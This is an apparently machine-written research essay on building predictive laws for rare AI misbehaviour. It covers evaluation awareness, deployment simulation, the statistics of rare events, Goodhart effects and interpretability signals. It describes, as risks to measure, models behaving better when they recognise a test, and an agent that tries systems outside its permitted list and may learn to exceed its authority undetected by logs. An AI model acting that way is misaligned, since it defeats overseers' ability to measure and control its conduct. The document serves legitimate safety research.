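A law of behaviour needs an outcome that does not depend on one team's prompts or scoring. To test this, two teams could each design tasks and scoring rules from the same written definition of the behaviour, then measure the same models. If one team finds a rate of 1 in 100 and the other finds 1 in 10,000, a law fitted to either team's results describes that team's test rather than the behaviour.

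The law's variables must include the training data and the post-training as well as the model's size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training, and used another model to judge whether their answers showed signs of awareness of being tested. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of such answers rose from 0.5 percent after pretraining to 3.7 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percent over the same stages and reached 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. A formula based only on size and pretraining data would predict the same share for a given model at every stage. The direct test is to change one variable at a time and compare the change in behaviour with the law's prediction.

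If the chosen variables are sufficient, two models with the same values for all of them should behave alike, however their developers built them. Researchers can look for a counterexample by comparing models built with two very different recipes for which the law predicts the same rate of a behaviour. If the behaviour is rare, they would need many tasks. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from twice that rate by two standard errors would take about 120,000 tasks per model.

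Since chance affects what each run learns, the law should also predict how much the rate varies between runs. An average of 1 in 10,000 tasks could mean that every run has that rate, or that nine runs out of ten never show the behaviour and the tenth shows it once in 1,000 tasks. A developer releases only one of those models, and its rate may differ from the average. To check the predicted spread, a team could repeat the post-training with 20 random seeds. If the law is right, about 16 of the runs should have rates within its 80 percent range.

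For rare behaviours, it also matters how forecasts are scored. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a forecast of zero looks excellent because it is off by only 0.0001. Measuring the error in the logarithm of the rate shows how poor such a forecast is. Jones and colleagues predicted what share of system prompts would make a model prefer a misaligned answer. On the logarithmic measure, their tail forecasts had an average error of 1.05 powers of ten, a factor of about 11, compared with 4.1 powers of ten for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

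A law fitted on one side of an abrupt change will fail on the other, so developers also need a sign that a change is near. Progress measures for grokking gave such a sign, but only to people who already knew the final algorithm. A fair test would calculate the indicator for past abrupt changes, using only models from before each change. The test should also include behaviours that never changed, because an indicator that always gives a warning is useless.

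Finally, the predictions and the size of error that would count as failure should be on record before the developer trains the model. The nearest example so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), starts only after the new model exists. OpenAI researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the undesired replies. They tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools, in the reasoning models of the company's GPT-5 series.

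In 11 of the 20 categories, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation was closer than assuming the earlier model's rate in 8 of those 11, but in only 3 of the 9 where rates changed less. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and over all 20 categories the simulation was closer in only 11. This count ignores the size of the errors, however, and developers most need to foresee the large changes. The method estimates a rate by sampling and has no formula, so it cannot predict the effect of an untried training recipe.

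### An agent that exceeds its authority

An agent that carries out tasks by running commands might have a written list of the systems it may use. We count each time the computer logs show it trying to use a system that is not on the list. The logs do not depend on the agent's account of what it did. We count attempts rather than successes because a stricter firewall would reduce the successes without changing the agent.

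At a rate of 1 case in 10,000 tasks, a million tasks would produce about 100 cases. If we knew the rate exactly and the cases were independent, the count would usually fall between 80 and 120. But such a rate is hard to measure before release. A test of 10,000 tasks would find no cases 37 percent of the time. Even 30,000 tasks without a case would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

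Suppose a law predicts this rate with a standard error of 0.5 in its base-10 logarithm. The range within two standard errors is then 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, or 10 to 1,000 cases in a million tasks. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed, the expected number of cases is 194, higher than the central prediction of 100, because an upward error adds more cases than an equal downward error removes. A company with enough staff to investigate 200 cases would be understaffed 27 percent of the time. A standard error of 0.1 would narrow the range to 63 to 158 cases.

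Current methods are much less accurate. If the forecast for the agent had errors as large as those in Jones and colleagues' forecasts of misaligned answers, and the errors again followed a bell curve, the range would run from less than one case to more than 40,000.

The forecast also assumes that the agent's tasks stay similar. If a typical task takes 20 actions and every action carries the same risk, 1 case in 10,000 tasks means 1 in 200,000 actions. If customers then assign tasks that take 200 actions, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000 tasks. A developer could anticipate this increase with a law that included task length. But if the agent exceeds its authority mainly when it gets stuck, the law would need a measure of difficulty. Running easy and hard tasks of equal length would show which variable matters.

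### Objections to any such law

Behaviour may depend on too many details for a simple law to predict it. In a comment on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of the paper by Simon and colleagues, one reader notes that behaving like a gas is a very general property, while fracture strength can depend sensitively on the particular sample. The gas law gives the pressure in the air tank, but whether the tank bursts at that pressure depends on flaws in its steel. If behaviour resembles fracture strength, a few coarse variables will not predict it.

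Engineers do manage fracture, though. They break many samples to measure how strength varies, leave a safety margin, and test each tank above its working pressure. Developers could similarly accept that models vary, measure by how much, and test each one. But a manufacturer makes thousands of nearly identical tanks, whereas a developer trains few large models and changes the training recipe each time, so a distribution measured on last year's models may not describe the next one.

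A model also differs from a tank in that it can sometimes tell it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a law fitted to test results will underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, and running more of the same tests won't correct the error.

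Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognise than traditional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed awareness of evaluation about as often in the simulation as in ordinary use, unlike in traditional tests. Researchers outside AI companies lack these conversation records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chat data could help them.

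This reply works less well for agents, because a simulation must also reproduce how their tools respond. OpenAI's team found that differences between the simulated and real environments caused more error than changes in the conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared the judge's ratings with an internal signal that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Across 1,000 prompts, the correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models, and in four of them a random direction did better. The correlation may be low partly because at least about 94 percent of each model's answers showed no awareness, which left little variation to predict. Even so, a low rate of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

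Another objection is that a law may stop holding once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Choosing between models can have this effect even if the models themselves don't change. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate agents on 50,000 tasks each, and all of them have a true rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected count is 5 cases per agent, but there is a 56 percent chance that at least one agent has 0 or 1. If the developer picks the agent with the lowest count, there is therefore a 56 percent chance that its measured rate is a fifth of the true rate or less.

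Testing the chosen agent again on new tasks corrects this mistake. Training against the measure causes a more lasting problem, because the agent may learn to exceed its authority in ways the logs miss. The curves for reward over-optimisation suggest that a law could partly account for this by including the amount of optimisation as a variable. But researchers could fit those curves only because they had a separate measure of true quality. Developers can also keep a separate measure of conduct, but only if they never use it to train or choose models.

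### Where could the missing variables come from?

Researchers can look for the variables by comparing many models without knowing how they work, as Ruan and colleagues did to find their three axes of ability. But this takes many models. With five candidate variables, a formula with a separate effect for each variable and an interaction for each pair has 16 constants. Fitting it takes at least 16 models, which leaves none for checking the result. With ten variables, the minimum is 56. Researchers could use small models to reach these numbers, but some behaviours may appear only in large ones.

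The alternative is to look for variables inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal features and algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour, might supply variables before anyone fully understands them. Thermometers similarly gave useful readings long before physicists explained temperature by molecular motion.

The signal for evaluation awareness shows what this approach can do at present. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* added the signal to a model's activations while the model wrote, and the judge's rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though its natural variation barely predicts the ratings. A developer could add the signal at increasing strengths and measure how an agent's behaviour changes. Weakening the signal would be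 more useful, because it might reveal how the agent acts when it doesn't think it is being tested. But subtracting the signal did not consistently lower the ratings, which were already close to zero.

A useful variable must also mean the same thing in different models. Manek found that the layer where such a signal is clearest moves as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, it lies about 96 percent of the way through the network in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but within about the first 3 percent in those with 14 and 32 billion. Gemma 2 shows a similar shift, but in Llama 3.2 the signal is clearest nearer the middle. Researchers therefore can't assume that a probe built for one model will work at the same relative depth in a larger one, and if they find a signal at a different depth, they have to show that it is the same quantity.

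Simon and colleagues expect the approaches to support each other. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In their view, learning mechanics by itself is too low-level to answer questions about meaning, while interpretability is still largely qualitative. They note that nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in an image. Theory could instead be used to work out when interpretability's basic assumptions hold, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations.

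*Quick Paper Review*, written from the perspective of interpretability and AI safety, argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms a particular network has learned, let alone of auditing the network. The author also considers simple models of superposition more productive than the rest of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders, which separate overlapping features and are used in production by at least one leading developer. This is a strong objection to relying on learning mechanics alone. It does not rule out a law of behaviour whose variables come from interpretability, but such a law would depend on understanding part of the network.

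Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, supports a theory that connects the two levels by relating training data to the structures that form inside a model. He compares AI to the steam engine, which he argues people could not make safe without understanding it scientifically. Such a theory would be especially useful for a law of behaviour because developers can choose the data but can't directly set an internal signal during training. But inspections and stronger steel also made steam engines safer, so the comparison supports testing individual models as well as developing theory.

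Researchers can also combine the two searches. If two models match on every known variable but behave differently, comparing their internals may reveal a missing variable. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned were such a case, and later work found an internal difference between those that used the shortcut and those that relied more on grammar. The next step would be to measure that difference in new copies and use it to predict their behaviour before testing them.
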